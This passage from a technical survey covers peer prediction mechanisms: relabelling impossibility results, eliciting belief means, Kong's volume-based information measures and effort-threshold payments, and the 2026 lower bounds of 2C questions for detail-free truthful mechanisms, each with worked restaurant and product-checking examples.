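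The characterisation takes the number of questions as given, and Aznag and colleagues later studied how small it can be. A second outcome made the variance elicitable, but extra questions don't help with Alice's belief in the same way, because each is about a different restaurant. They show how Bob usually answers but don't provide a second draw from her belief about this restaurant.

The moving border also explains why graders ignored the designer's threshold. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments put the border at the peer's usual frequency of "high", and the designer cannot move it. Paying for plain agreement fixes the border at 50%, which is worse. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, impressions follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and the designer sets the threshold at 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 thinks her peer has only a 48% chance of being above the threshold, so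 she reports "low". The threshold graders use then rises until everyone reports "low" about everything. Frongillo and colleagues propose asking for a finer report, such as low, medium or high, paying for it with a tuned version of Correlated Agreement, and converting it to "high" or "low" afterwards. When impressions are normally distributed, this gives the designer more stable thresholds to choose from, but still not every threshold.

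### Why outside knowledge is needed to tell honesty from relabelling

Zheng and colleagues also have a result that covers every payment rule, however complicated, as long as respondents use consistent strategies. Suppose two graders judge essays "high" or "low", and the designer knows the following table but not which row belongs to which of Alice's signals:

| | Bob: high | Bob: low |
|---|---|---|
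| **Alice: one signal** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Alice: the other signal** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the designer knows that the graders tend to agree, the first row must be "high". If the graders might instead have opposite standards, the first row could have either label, and then no mechanism is strictly truthful. As with the two towns, Alice earns the same by swapping her answers in one case as she does by answering honestly in the other, so she can't earn strictly more by honesty in both.

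In general, a property can be elicited only if no two distributions that the designer considers possible differ solely in how one respondent's reports are labelled. A detail-free mechanism can never meet this condition, so strict truthfulness always requires some knowledge from outside the reports.

Zheng and colleagues' theorem also strengthens a result by Shnayder and colleagues, who showed that a designer who knows only the signs of Delta can't break the tie between honesty and swapping "ape" with "monkey" by choosing different scores. The theorem implies that no other mechanism can break the tie either, even one that combines answers from many tasks to set payments. The argument doesn't extend to merging the two labels, because it needs a strategy that another strategy can undo. If Alice writes "ape" for every monkey, no rule applied to her reports can recover which animals she believed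 were monkeys.

A designer who knows that graders agree can rule out a swap by Alice alone, but not a swap by both. If both graders reverse their answers in the table above, the distribution of reports doesn't change, so even a designer who knows U exactly would pay them the same. This is a special case of the impossibility result Kong and Schoenebeck proved for respondents who all relabel together. In the restaurant example, though, a designer who knows that "yes" should be the more common answer would notice the swap.

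Researchers have since accepted the limit and looked for mild assumptions that avoid it. *Carrot and Stick* (2024), which deals with comparisons between items, states that a mechanism would need knowledge of the prior to detect relabelling. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) considers organisations that jointly train a machine-learning model without pooling their data. If they all agreed to swap the labels "cat" and "dog", they would lose nothing. But if fewer than half of them join any one such scheme, honest organisations earn strictly more than the colluders. If more than half join, the honest organisations are the ones departing from the majority. The assumption that fewer than half will join the same scheme is reasonable for hospitals or banks that don't trust one another, but less so for anonymous accounts, because one person could open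 hundreds of them.

### Asking for the mean of a belief

So far Alice has reported her signal, but a designer may care more about what she concludes from it, such as how good she now thinks the restaurant is. The restaurant's true quality is called the state. Abernethy and Frongillo showed in 2012 that when the state becomes known later, payments can elicit any property that is linear in her belief about it, the simplest being the mean. In peer prediction the state stays hidden, and payments can no longer elicit most of these properties.

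Zheng and colleagues prove this under the following assumptions:

- There are two respondents, and their signals are independent given the state.
- The designer is uncertain how likely each signal is in each state. The uncertainty can be tiny, but the probabilities must be free to vary slightly in every direction.
- If there are several tasks, the designer uses a scoring mechanism.
- Each respondent reports a linear property that isn't constant.

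Under these conditions, a property is elicitable only if it reveals the respondent's whole belief about the state. The test for this uses a matrix with one row for each number in the report, listing that number's value in each state, and a final row of ones. The matrix must have as many linearly independent rows as there are states.

With two states, good and mediocre, the mean passes because it is equivalent to the probability that the restaurant is good. If quality can instead be 0, 1 or 2, the matrix for the mean has rows (0, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1). A matrix with two rows can't have rank three, so the mean fails. Also asking for the mean of the squared quality adds the row (0, 1, 4) and raises the rank to three, but the two means determine the whole belief.

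An example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the three levels of quality are equally common, and the designer can't rule out either of these populations:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of restaurants of quality 0, 1 and 2 that Bob likes | 10%, 50%, 90% | 20%, 30%, 100% |
| Share that Alice likes | 10%, 10%, 80% | 10%, 20%, 70% |
| Bob's expected quality after a good meal / a bad meal | 1.53 / 0.47 | 1.53 / 0.47 |
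| Share of all restaurants that Bob likes | 50% | 50% |
| Alice's expected quality after a good meal | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Her probability that Bob had a good meal too | 78% | 78% |

Bob's honest reports look the same in both populations, and so does Alice's belief about them, so her expected payment for any given report is the same. If reporting 1.7 gives her the highest expected payment in population 1, it also does in population 2, where the honest answer is 1.6.

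Bob's liking rates in the two populations differ by 0.1 × (1, −2, 1). This difference doesn't show up in his reports because it changes neither how many restaurants he likes nor his expected quality after each kind of meal. Such a pattern exists whenever a property fails the rank test, and the designer's uncertainty only has to be wide enough to contain a small multiple of it.

In this example, even a mechanism that isn't a scoring mechanism would fail, because Alice's and Bob's signals have the same joint distribution in both populations. The general proof matches the two populations for only one of Alice's signals, so the theorem leaves open whether a mechanism that uses all her reports together could sometimes do better.

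The uncertainty matters more. If the designer knew that Bob likes 10%, 50% and 90% of restaurants at the three levels, then Alice's probability that he had a good meal would be 0.1 plus 0.4 times her expected quality. The designer could convert her report into that probability and pay her with the quadratic rule, and she would do best to report her true mean. The same rule would lead her to report 1.7 instead of 1.6 in population 2.

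### Asking for the whole belief

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a designer in this position who wants a linear property should ask for the whole belief and calculate the property from it. That works only if the peers' signals carry enough information. Alice's belief about her peers' signals is her belief about the state multiplied by a matrix of the probabilities of each combination of peer signals in each state. If the matrix's rank is less than the number of states, two different beliefs about the state can lead to the same belief about the peers' signals. No payment can then separate those two beliefs if the designer is uncertain in the sense above and uses a scoring mechanism or a single question.

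Bob alone fails this test when there are three levels of quality, because he either likes a restaurant or doesn't. Suppose he likes 10% of restaurants of quality 0, 50% of those of quality 1 and 90% of those of quality 2. Alice then gives him a 50% chance of liking a restaurant whether she is sure its quality is 1 or thinks 0 and 2 are equally likely. Adding a third diner with the same tastes, Carol, solves the problem. Alice expects Bob and Carol to agree with probability 50% if she is sure the quality is 1, and 82% if she thinks 0 and 2 are equally likely.

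When the rank is high enough and the designer knows how common each state is, a mechanism exists. Kong and Schoenebeck proposed it in *Water from Two Rocks* (2018), and Zheng and colleagues show that it works in every case where the belief is elicitable under these assumptions. Each respondent reports a probability for each state. The designer combines the peers' reports by Bayes' rule into a single belief g, the one that somebody who had seen all their signals would hold. If Alice reports r, she receives

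ln Σ r(ω)g(ω)/μ(ω)

where the sum is over the states ω, and μ(ω) is how common each state is.

The formula amounts to the logarithmic scoring rule applied to Alice's forecast of her peers' signals. By Bayes' rule, g(ω)/μ(ω) is the probability of those signals in state ω divided by their overall probability. The sum is therefore the probability that r implies for the signals, divided by the same overall probability. Alice can't influence the divisor, so she does best when r implies her true forecast. The rank condition ensures that only her true belief implies that forecast.

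In population 1, when Alice has had a good meal and reports her belief honestly, she receives ln(0.78/0.50) = 0.44 if Bob also had a good meal and ln(0.22/0.50) = −0.82 if he didn't. The designer doesn't need to know how often Bob likes each kind of restaurant, because Bob's reported belief contains that information. One question is enough because the payment uses no other tasks.

The drawbacks are that participants must report probabilities, which Shnayder and colleagues wanted to avoid, and that the payment has no lower limit. If Alice is certain that the quality is 0 and Bob is certain that it is 2, the formula gives the logarithm of zero. The mechanism also treats two signals that lead to the same belief as one. *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (2021) argues that this loses little, and sets a goal called posterior truthfulness, under which a report is judged by the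 belief it implies.

Asking for beliefs doesn't get rid of joint relabelling either. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market in which traders forecast a yes/no event that nobody will ever check. If every trader reports her probability of "no" as her probability of "yes" and expects the others to do the same, each has almost nothing to gain by reporting honestly instead. The paper mentions this equilibrium for completeness but describes it as no practical concern, because traders are so unlikely to coordinate on it.

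## A wider family of finite-question mechanisms, and payment for effort (2021–2022)

Squared DMI was at first the only known measure with an exact guarantee from a finite batch of questions. Kong's 2021 paper added a family of such measures by treating information as a volume. The new mechanisms generally need more questions than the determinant mechanism, and Kong sees no need for them when answering is effortless. They matter when respondents can choose how carefully to work, because the determinant mechanism sometimes pays the same for careless and careful work.

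### Information as a volume

If Alice can turn the table U into A U by playing some strategy A, Kong calls A U less informative than U. Kong defines the volume mutual information of U as the volume of the set of all such tables.

With two answer options, this set is easy to draw. Alice's lies don't change how often Bob says "yes", so two numbers describe any table she can reach: how often she says "yes" about restaurants Bob likes, and how often she says it about those he dislikes. In the running example, honesty gives 80% and 60%, or the point (0.8, 0.6) in a square. Reversing every answer gives (0.2, 0.4), always saying "yes" gives (1, 1), and always saying "no" gives (0, 0). By mixing these four strategies, she can reach every point in the parallelogram with these corners, which has an area of 0.2. Measured in joint probabilities, the area is 2|det U| = 0.075.

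The data processing inequality follows because two lies in a row amount to a single lie. If Alice lies, any table that a further lie could produce from her reports is one that a single lie could have produced from her signals. The set for the reports therefore lies inside the set for the signals, and its volume can't be larger. If her reports don't depend on her signals, the parallelogram flattens to a line with no area, so she earns nothing.

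The argument still works if some tables count for more than others. The designer can choose any nonnegative density w and integrate it over the set instead of measuring the set's volume. Each density gives a different measure.

### From a density to a finite number of questions

Plain volume, where w is the same everywhere, is proportional to |det U|^(C − 1), so it again depends on the determinant. Each row of A U is a row of A multiplied by U, which scales volumes by |det U|. The columns of A must sum to one, so Alice can choose only C − 1 rows freely, and each contributes one factor of |det U|.

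With three options, this is squared DMI. With two, it is |det U|, and multiplying it by |det U| again gives squared DMI. The product still obeys the data processing inequality, because neither factor can rise when Alice lies. With more than three options, squared DMI is a root of the plain volume or of its square, so it ranks all tables in the same order as the volume does.

For any other density, the measure is |det U| to the power C − 1, multiplied by a constant and by the average of w(A U) over all strategies A. If w is a polynomial of degree d, so is this average, because averaging over A changes only the coefficients. The measure is then a polynomial of degree d + C(C − 1) when the number of options is odd. When it is even, the designer multiplies the measure by |det U| to remove the absolute value, which raises the degree to d + C². The degree is the number of questions needed, so every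 polynomial density gives a dominantly truthful mechanism for a finite batch.

Kong's main example for yes/no questions is a density that she calls the mountain:

w(U) = 16 × U(yes, yes) × U(yes, no) × U(no, yes) × U(no, no)

It is highest when all four entries are equal and falls to zero when any of them is zero. Its degree is four, so the mechanism needs 4 + 2² = 8 questions. The designer estimates det U from the first two questions and again from the next two, then estimates the average density from the last four. The payment is twice the product of the three estimates. For example, if Alice and Bob both answer yes, no, yes, no, yes, yes, no, no, they each receive 2 × 4/9 = 0.89 points.

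The shape of the density determines which errors cost the most. Suppose that half of a set of products are bad, and that Bob always recognises them. Alice can make either of two kinds of error:

- One-sided: she calls every bad product bad, but also 40% of the good ones.
- Two-sided: she misjudges 20% of the bad products and 20% of the good ones.

The determinant of her strategy is 0.6 in both cases, so the two parallelograms have the same area and the determinant mechanism pays the same for both. But the parallelogram for one-sided errors extends along the edges of the square, where the mountain density is zero, so its average density is 0.0353, compared with 0.0384 for two-sided errors. The mountain mechanism therefore pays about 9% more for two-sided errors. Kong also gives a "basin" density, which is lowest in the middle. The mechanism that uses it needs six questions and pays more for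 one-sided errors.

### What the wider family costs

For ratings from one to five stars, any mechanism built directly from a polynomial density needs at least 20 questions, twice as many as the determinant mechanism. In 2026, Kong gave a cheaper construction. The designer picks any polynomial P whose value doesn't change when Alice relabels her answers, and pays an estimate of

(det U)² × (P(U) + M)

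where M is a large enough constant. A lie might raise P, but it also shrinks the squared determinant. For small departures from honesty, both effects are at most or at least proportional to the size of the lie, so a large M makes the loss outweigh the gain. This needs only 2C questions plus the degree of P, or 12 for five-star ratings when P has degree two.

Kong proved in the same paper that every polynomial measure of this kind for C × C tables contains the squared determinant, as this formula does. The wider family therefore can't help the diners whose five-star ratings have a determinant of zero.

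Volume also protects only one respondent's payment from that respondent's own lies. Bob's payment must be based on the tables he could produce, which means applying the formula to U with its rows and columns swapped. Aznag and colleagues distinguish measures that guard against one respondent's lies from those that guard against both respondents' lies.

The mountain mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy, but unlike the determinant mechanism it isn't informed truthful, because people can sometimes all earn more by lying. Suppose that Alice and Bob always agree and honestly say "yes" 90% of the time. If each of them changes a fifth of their "yes" answers to "no", both their expected payments roughly triple, because the answers become more evenly divided and the density is higher there. Because honesty is dominant, either would earn still more by going back to it while the other kept lying.

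Aznag and colleagues found a measure for yes/no questions that avoids this problem and needs six questions:

16(det U)² × (1 + a² + b²)

Here a is the difference between how often Alice says "yes" and how often she says "no", and b is the same difference for Bob. Neither respondent can raise this measure by lying. It gives somewhat higher payments than squared DMI when one answer is much more common than the other.

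### What the buyer wants

Dominant truthfulness ensures that Alice reports what she thinks, but not that she works hard enough to form a useful opinion. Kong's 2021 paper therefore adds a buyer who pays for the answers, and models low effort as noise. If both respondents make a full effort, their signals follow a table G. With less effort, each receives a garbled version of their full-effort signals, described by a stochastic matrix N for Alice and K for Bob. The table of their honest reports is then U = N G Kᵀ.

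The buyer chooses the two expected payments to maximise

value of U − payment to Alice − payment to Bob

knowing that each respondent will choose the effort that maximises their own payment minus its cost, given what the other does. If several combinations of effort are equilibria, Kong assumes that the respondents settle on the one that is best for whichever of them gains less. She also assumes that adding noise never costs a respondent more effort and never makes the answers more valuable.

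In her example, Alice and Bob check the quality of products. Bob can guess, or do a quick check that costs him 1. Alice has three choices, and the last column assumes that Bob does his quick check:

| Alice's effort | Bad products she calls bad | Good products she calls bad | Cost to Alice | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Quick check | 100% | 40% | 1 | 15 |
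| Careful check | 80% | 20% | 10 | 50 |

No one will work at a loss, so the buyer can keep at most 15 − 1 − 1 = 13 if Alice does the quick check and 50 − 10 − 1 = 39 if she does the careful one. The two checks produce the one-sided and two-sided errors described earlier, which the determinant mechanism can't distinguish. Alice therefore does the quick check however much the mechanism pays, and the buyer never keeps more than 13.

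### The threshold payment

The best payment rule uses a threshold. The buyer works out which efforts maximise the value of the answers minus the cost of producing them, and U* is the resulting table. Alice receives a fixed sum, just above the cost of her part, if the reports are at least as informative as U*, meaning that some strategy of hers could turn their table into U*. Otherwise she receives nothing. Bob's payment works the same way with rows and columns swapped.

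If Bob does his part and det U* isn't zero, Alice can reach the threshold only with signals that she could garble into those of the careful check. Such signals cost her at least as much as the careful check does, so she chooses the careful check. The quick check doesn't produce such signals, because no strategy turns its one-sided errors into the careful check's two-sided ones. Lying can't help Alice either, because it never makes a table more informative. The buyer keeps almost 39, and no scheme could do better.

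No finite batch can pay this amount on average, because the average payment from a finite batch is a polynomial, which can't jump at the threshold. Kong approximates the density with a polynomial, since approximating the jump directly might break the data processing inequality and so lose the guarantee of honesty. If all the density is at the single table U*, the volume is 1 when Alice could reach U* and 0 otherwise, which is exactly the threshold payment. A polynomial density can approximate this spike, and every polynomial density gives an exactly truthful mechanism.

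The designer takes the densities from the Dirichlet family of probability distributions. Each density is proportional to the product of the entries U(x, y), each raised to the power αU*(x, y) − 1, where α is a whole number that makes these powers whole numbers too. As α grows, the density concentrates around U*. But U* lies at a corner of the set of tables that Alice can reach from it, so part of even a very narrow peak centred there would fall outside the set. The designer therefore centres the peak on a slightly less informative table.

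The mechanism needs α − C questions if the number of options is odd. If it is even, the designer squares the volume to remove the absolute value, which doubles the number of questions to 2(α − C). Squaring doesn't change the payment in the limit, where it is 0 or 1. Kong illustrates yes/no questions with α equal to 20, 50 and 100, which require 36, 96 and 196 questions. The width of the peak is proportional to 1/√α, so making the threshold twice as sharp takes about four times as many questions.

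How sharp the peak must be depends on the choices available. Suppose again that half of the products are bad and Bob is always right, and keep Alice's costs from the example. The table below gives the average payment Alice must receive for the careful check to prefer it to the quick one. In the three Dirichlet rows, the peak is at a table where she calls 75% of bad products and 25% of good ones bad.

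| Density | Questions | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (squared DMI) | 4 | No amount is enough |
| Mountain | 8 | 114 |
| Dirichlet, α = 16 | 28 | 21 |
| Dirichlet, α = 40 | 76 | 12 |
| Dirichlet, α = 80 | 156 | Just over 10 |
| Exact threshold | No finite number | Just over 10 |

The mountain density favours the right kind of work, but so weakly that the buyer would have to pay Alice more than twice the 50 her answers are worth. With 76 questions, the buyer overpays by only a fifth.

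Kong proves that, for a large enough α, the buyer gets as close as desired to the best possible result. The proof assumes that respondents will keep to an effort level when switching would gain them only a tiny amount. This assumption applies only to effort, and honest reporting remains exactly dominant for every α.

### What the buyer has to know

These mechanisms are detail-free, but a buyer who wants a good threshold must know what each level of effort costs and how the answers would be distributed at full effort. Kong points out that this is less than knowing the answers, since a buyer may know that 10% of products are bad without knowing which ones.

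Even so, a sharp peak requires the designer to estimate such frequencies accurately. The volume counts only tables in which Bob's answers have the same frequencies as in the actual reports, and the density is low if those frequencies differ from what the designer expected. For example, the mechanism with 156 questions pays Alice about 10 for a careful check when half of the products are bad. If 60% were bad, she would earn less than 1 on average, even if neither she nor Bob ever made a mistake. She would still have no reason to lie, but she would no longer have a reason to check carefully. Kong suggests a smaller α when the buyer is unsure of the threshold. This makes the payment less sensitive to such errors but also less sharp.

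Kong's threshold applies to the underlying table of probabilities, not to the noisy score from one batch, so it isn't equivalent to the simpler rule of paying a fixed bonus whenever a batch's score exceeds some cut-off. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains that the usual guarantees assume respondents' utility rises linearly with the score. A bonus with a cut-off breaks that assumption, so honesty may no longer be the best strategy.

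## The minimum number of questions (2026)

All the detail-free mechanisms described so far that have an exact guarantee need at least 2C questions. With yes/no answers, the determinant mechanism needs four and the others need six or more. Two papers from 2026 prove that no detail-free mechanism with an exact guarantee can use fewer than 2C. Aznag and colleagues proved this for yes/no answers, and Kong (2026), in *The Algebraic Limits of Polynomial Information Measures*, extended the bound to any number of options.

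Both papers treat Alice's expected payment as a function of U. Both require it to be zero when the reports are independent and to obey the data processing inequality, so that no lie raises it in any population. Her expected payment for honest answers is therefore never negative, because otherwise she could raise it to zero by always giving the same answer.

### Yes/no questions

The expected payment from T questions is a polynomial of degree at most T in the entries of U. With two options, reports are independent exactly when det U is zero, so the expected payment must be zero wherever det U is. A polynomial in one variable that is zero at x = 2 has x − 2 as a factor. Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, the counterpart for polynomials in several variables, implies that the expected payment is det U times another polynomial, Q.

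Q must be zero at independent tables too. A small change to such a table can make its determinant either positive or negative. If Q were positive there, it would still be positive nearby, so the product would be negative wherever the determinant was. The same happens with the signs reversed if Q were negative. But the expected payment is never negative, so Q must contain a second factor of det U. The expected payment therefore has the form

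(det U)² × R(U)

where R is a polynomial. Since (det U)² has degree four, three or fewer questions leave no room for it unless R is zero. The only admissible expected payment is then zero. Aznag and colleagues state this for any number of options, but their proof relies on a factorisation that they establish only for yes/no answers. Kong's theorems cover the other cases.

With four questions, R is a constant, so the expected payment must be a multiple of squared DMI. With five, R could be a weighted sum of the four entries of U. But neither Alice nor Bob can change the expected payment by relabelling, so all four weights must be equal. The entries of U sum to one, so R is again a constant. A fifth question can therefore make the payment less noisy, but the expected payment is still a multiple of squared DMI.

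Aznag and colleagues scale the measure to 16(det U)², which has a maximum of 1. They also prove that only one payment rule with this average ignores the order of the questions. For four restaurants, it pays:

- 8/3 if Alice and Bob agree about all four and say "yes" to two of them
- 8/3 if they disagree about all four and each says "yes" to two
- −4/3 if each of the four combinations of answers occurs once
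- 0 in every other case

A designer who wants an exact guarantee from four yes/no questions can change these payments only by rescaling them or by adding adjustments that depend on the order of the questions and cancel out on average.

### More choice from six questions

Six questions are enough for other measures, including the formula from the previous section, 16(det U)² × (1 + a² + b²), where a is the difference between how often Alice says "yes" and how often she says "no", and b is the same difference for Bob. The designer computes the four-question payment from the first four restaurants, then multiplies it by 3 if Alice and Bob each repeat their own answer on the last two, by 1 if only one of them does, and by −1 if neither does. (Aznag and colleagues' definition uses all six questions in the first step, but the average payment equals the formula only if the two steps use separate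 questions.) Honest diners in the running example expect 0.034 from this rule, compared with 0.0225 from squared DMI on the same scale.

The rule pays more when answers are lopsided, so Alice might hope to gain by saying "yes" more often. To show that she can't, Aznag and colleagues break every yes/no strategy down into swaps of the two names and shifts, in which she changes a share λ of her "no" answers to "yes". A shift multiplies det U by 1 − λ and moves a closer to 1. For a small λ, the squared determinant falls by a fraction 2λ, while a² changes by 2λa(1 − a). The measure falls as long as

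a(1 − a) < 1 + a² + b²

This always holds, because the left-hand side is at most 1/4. Larger shifts are sequences of small ones, and the same reasoning applies to Bob. The calculation also works with any number above 1/8 in place of the 1, so six questions allow infinitely many measures.

Uniqueness at five questions depends on requiring that Bob's lies, as well as Alice's own, can't raise her expected payment. Suppose the designer computes Alice's four-question payment but pays it only if Bob says "yes" to a fifth question. Her expected payment is then 16(det U)² times the probability that Bob says "yes". She can't influence that probability, so honesty is still her dominant strategy. But if the designer pays Bob the same way, the two may do better by lying together. Two people who always agree and like 10% of restaurants would earn nine times as much if they both swapped "yes" and "no".

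### Any number of options

A table with three or more options contains several 2 × 2 determinants, and Aznag and colleagues' algebra shows only that the expected payment is a sum of multiples of them. A proof can also no longer rely only on the payment being never negative and being zero for independent reports. The sum of the squared entries of the Delta matrix has both properties and a degree of only four, but in the animal example, Alice can raise it from 0.045 to 0.059 by writing "ape" for every monkey. A proof for C options therefore has to make more use of the data processing inequality.

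Kong's proof begins with a respondent who never uses one of the answers. Suppose that Alice can say "yes", "no" or "unsure" but never says "unsure". Any smooth measure that meets the two conditions must then be zero. Smooth means that the measure has a well-defined slope in every direction, even at tables that contain zeros, and that the slope varies continuously. All polynomials are smooth. In outline, the argument is:

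1. Suppose Alice starts saying "unsure" about a few of the restaurants to which she used to say "yes", and picks them at random. The measure can't rise, because random changes add no information. It can't fall either, because she could restore the original table by saying "yes" about them again, and that lie can't raise the measure.
2. Suppose instead that she picks them because of something she noticed. The measure still can't fall, for the same reason.
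3. In the running example, Bob likes 80% of the restaurants to which Alice says "yes". Take a first group, making up 0.6% of all restaurants, that Bob always likes, and a second group, making up 0.4%, of which he likes half. He likes 80% of the two groups together, so moving both to "unsure" has the same effect as a random choice, which is none. For small groups, the effects on a smooth measure add up. Neither effect can be negative, so both must be zero. The same reasoning works for any small group.
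4. Moving a small group from "yes" to "unsure" therefore has no effect, and nor does moving one from "no" to "unsure". It follows that moving one directly from "no" to "yes" has no effect either. Alice's "no" answers can turn into "yes" bit by bit without changing the measure. In the end she always says "yes", so the measure is zero, and it must have been zero from the start.

The effects in steps 3 and 4 are zero only to first order, meaning that as the group shrinks, any remaining change becomes negligible compared with the group's size. This is enough for step 4 because a quantity whose slope is zero everywhere along a path is constant on that path.

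The next step extends the result to tables in which every answer appears but one row is a blend of the others. In the 3 × 3 example of related opinions with a zero determinant, Alice's third row was the average of the first two. She could produce the same table by starting from one in which she gives only the answers 1 and 2, equally often, and changing a third of each to "3" at random. The starting table has an unused answer, so its measure is zero. The change can't raise the measure, so it stays zero.

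The argument so far holds for any smooth measure, but the last step requires the measure to be a polynomial. Tables with a blended row all have a zero determinant, and they fill a solid patch of the surface where det U = 0. A polynomial that is zero throughout such a patch is zero on the whole surface, so it has det U as a factor. The sign argument from the yes/no case then gives a second factor of det U. Every admissible polynomial measure is therefore (det U)² times a polynomial.

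The squared determinant has degree 2C, so producing it takes at least 2C questions. Five-star ratings, where C = 5, need at least ten. The determinant mechanism works with 2C questions, so that number is also sufficient.

With 2C or 2C + 1 questions, squared DMI is still the only measure, up to scale, that guards against both respondents' lies. With 2C + 2 or more, Kong's formula from the previous section, (det U)² × (P(U) + M), gives other measures. The six-question measure above is one of them, with P(U) = a² + b².

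Having a squared determinant as a factor isn't sufficient, because the other factor can be negative in some populations or rise too quickly when somebody lies. Kong proves that deciding whether a given polynomial obeys the data processing inequality is coNP-hard when C is part of the input. An efficient general test would therefore imply P = NP.

### Why Shannon information escapes

Shannon information meets both conditions, but it is still 0.0188 for Alice and Bob if their forms add an "unsure" option that neither uses. The proof fails at step 3 because the effects of small groups don't add up.

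If Alice switches to "unsure" only for the restaurants that Bob always likes, Shannon information rises by about 0.0013. If she switches only for the group of which he likes half, it rises by about 0.0009. If she switches for both groups together, it doesn't change. This happens because the logarithm in the formula makes the slope infinite at zero, so the proportion of a group that Bob likes matters however small the group is.

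No mechanism with a fixed number of questions can reproduce this behaviour on average, because its expected payment is a polynomial and therefore smooth. This smoothness lets a finite batch give exactly the right average, but it also makes the payment insensitive to answers that respondents hardly ever use.

### Related opinions that earn nothing

The determinant mechanism pays nothing on average for the 3 × 3 table with the blended row, and the theorem shows that the same is true of every rule that uses a finite number of questions and meets the two conditions. Yet the respondents' opinions are far from independent. The table's Shannon information is 0.058, about three times that of the restaurant table. If the designer knew the signs, Correlated Agreement would pay honest respondents 0.11 per bonus task, compared with 0.075 for Alice and Bob.

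The same limit applies to diners whose opinions are related only through a restaurant's type. If they rate restaurants from one to five stars, a positive expected payment requires at least five types, and respondents' rating patterns must differ enough from type to type to make the determinant nonzero.

An unused answer has the same effect. If a designer adds "unsure" to both forms and nobody chooses it, both expected payments fall to zero, even though the "yes" and "no" answers are as closely related as before. The designer can't avoid this by removing unused options after seeing the reports, because the theorem covers any way of computing payments from a fixed number of questions, including that one. To keep the four-question guarantee, the designer must leave the option out or decide in advance which other answer to count it as.

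### Different answer sets

The determinant mechanism's inability to pay respondents with different numbers of options is, as Kong proves, unavoidable for the one with more options.

Suppose Alice rates restaurants from one to five stars and Bob says "yes" or "no". Alice's most informative reports would match Bob's answers perfectly, with five stars for every "yes" and one star for every "no". She would never use the other three ratings, so her expected payment would be zero. Any other table of their answers in which Bob says "yes" just as often is a garbled version of this one, and garbling can't raise her expected payment. So she expects zero in every population, however many questions she answers. The same happens if both answer a yes/no question but only Alice's form also offers "don't know".

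The designer can still give Bob a reason to be honest, and four questions are enough. In the table U, the rows are Bob's answers and the columns are Alice's ratings. Bob can't increase det(U Uᵀ) by lying, by the data processing inequality. This determinant is the sum, over all pairs of star ratings, of the squared determinant of the 2 × 2 table for those two ratings.

To pay by this measure, the designer splits four restaurants into two parts, as in the determinant mechanism. Bob's payment is nonzero only if he says "yes" once in each part and Alice uses the same two ratings in both. He earns $1 if Alice gives the same rating to both restaurants he said "yes" to, and owes $1 if she gives them different ratings. This measure is positive whenever Alice's and Bob's opinions are related at all, because Bob has only two options.

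For example, suppose Alice gives all five ratings equally often, and Bob likes 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the restaurants at each rating, from her lowest to her highest. He expects to earn 1.3 cents from four honest answers. Alice's ratings predict his opinions well, but an admissible rule can't pay her anything on average.

Bob's payment isn't protected from Alice's lies. If she gives one star to everything she thinks deserves one or two, and five stars to everything else, he expects 5.8 cents. When the two respondents have different numbers of options, a measure that guards against both respondents' lies must be zero in every population. This result applies to Bob's payment as well as Alice's, so the four-question rule doesn't count as a mutual information under Aznag and colleagues' two-sided definition.

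### What the bounds assume

The table lists the results for the person receiving the payment, when reports that are independent of her peer's must earn nothing on average.

| Answer options | Whose lies must never raise her payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C for each respondent | Her own | At least 2C questions, and (det U)² is always a factor |
| C for each respondent | Either respondent's | The same, and only multiples of (det U)² with 2C or 2C + 1 questions |
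| More for her than for her peer | Her own | Impossible with any fixed number of questions |
| n for her and more for her peer | Her own | 2n questions are necessary and sufficient |
| Different numbers | Either respondent's | Impossible with any fixed number of questions |

The first row holds under a weaker condition than dominant truthfulness. Kong's proof assumes only that, for every U, Alice can't gain by lying when Bob is honest. In a detail-free mechanism, this implies dominant truthfulness as long as Bob uses a consistent strategy, because his lies produce the same reports as honesty would in some other population. The bounds therefore also apply to detail-free informed truthful mechanisms.

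Frongillo studies joint-task strategies. Requiring honesty to withstand them can't reduce the number of questions needed either, because a mechanism that makes honesty the best joint-task strategy also makes it the best consistent strategy.

Kong also considers what happens without the condition that independent reports earn nothing. If the payment has to withstand only Alice's own lies, her expected payment can then include an amount that may depend on Bob's answers but not on hers, such as a flat fee. With fewer than 2C questions, this amount is her entire expected payment, so she earns as much by clicking at random as by being honest. Such a payment fails even the weaker definition of dominant truthfulness in Kong's 2021 paper. If the payment must also withstand Bob's lies, the amount has to be a constant.

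These bounds apply to mechanisms that must make honesty optimal for every U. The two-question mechanisms instead restrict U or need prior knowledge of it, according to Kong's 2019 comparison.

For yes/no answers, the expected payment in Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism is 2 det U. When opinions are positively correlated, as they assume, the determinant is positive and Alice can only lower it by lying. The proof needs a second factor of det U only because the determinant can be negative.

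Correlated Agreement with three or more options avoids the bound in a similar way. Its score table makes honesty optimal only for populations whose signs match what the designer expects, whereas Kong's proof compares tables with many different sign patterns. When the signs are estimated, the guarantee is only approximate, and the theorems don't limit how few questions an approximate guarantee needs. The theorems also assume that the designer fixes the number of questions in advance, so a mechanism that decides during the batch when to stop can use fewer questions on average.

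## Getting by with fewer questions under weaker requirements (2026)

The bound of 2C questions applies when no lie can raise a payment and the number of questions is fixed in advance. Dropping either condition can reduce the number needed. Kong relaxes the first with a rule that guards against only some lies and needs four questions for any number of answer options. Aznag and colleagues relax the second by letting the number of questions depend on the answers. For designers who want to keep both conditions, they also found the least noisy way to estimate the squared determinant from a fixed batch of questions.

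### Guarding against only some lies

Kong's rule pays the sum of the squared entries of the Delta matrix, known as quadratic mutual information (QMI):

QMI = Σ (U(x, y) − P(x)P(y))²

*USP* (Berrett and Samworth, 2021) uses the same quantity to test whether two variables, such as marital status and education, are related. The quantity is zero only when the variables are independent, and because it has degree four, four questions are enough to estimate it.

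If Alice answers the first two questions differently, both respondents receive nothing. If she gives the same answer to both, each respondent receives the total of:

- $1 if Bob's answers to questions 1 and 2 match
- −$2 if his answers to questions 1 and 3 match
- $1 if his answers to questions 3 and 4 match

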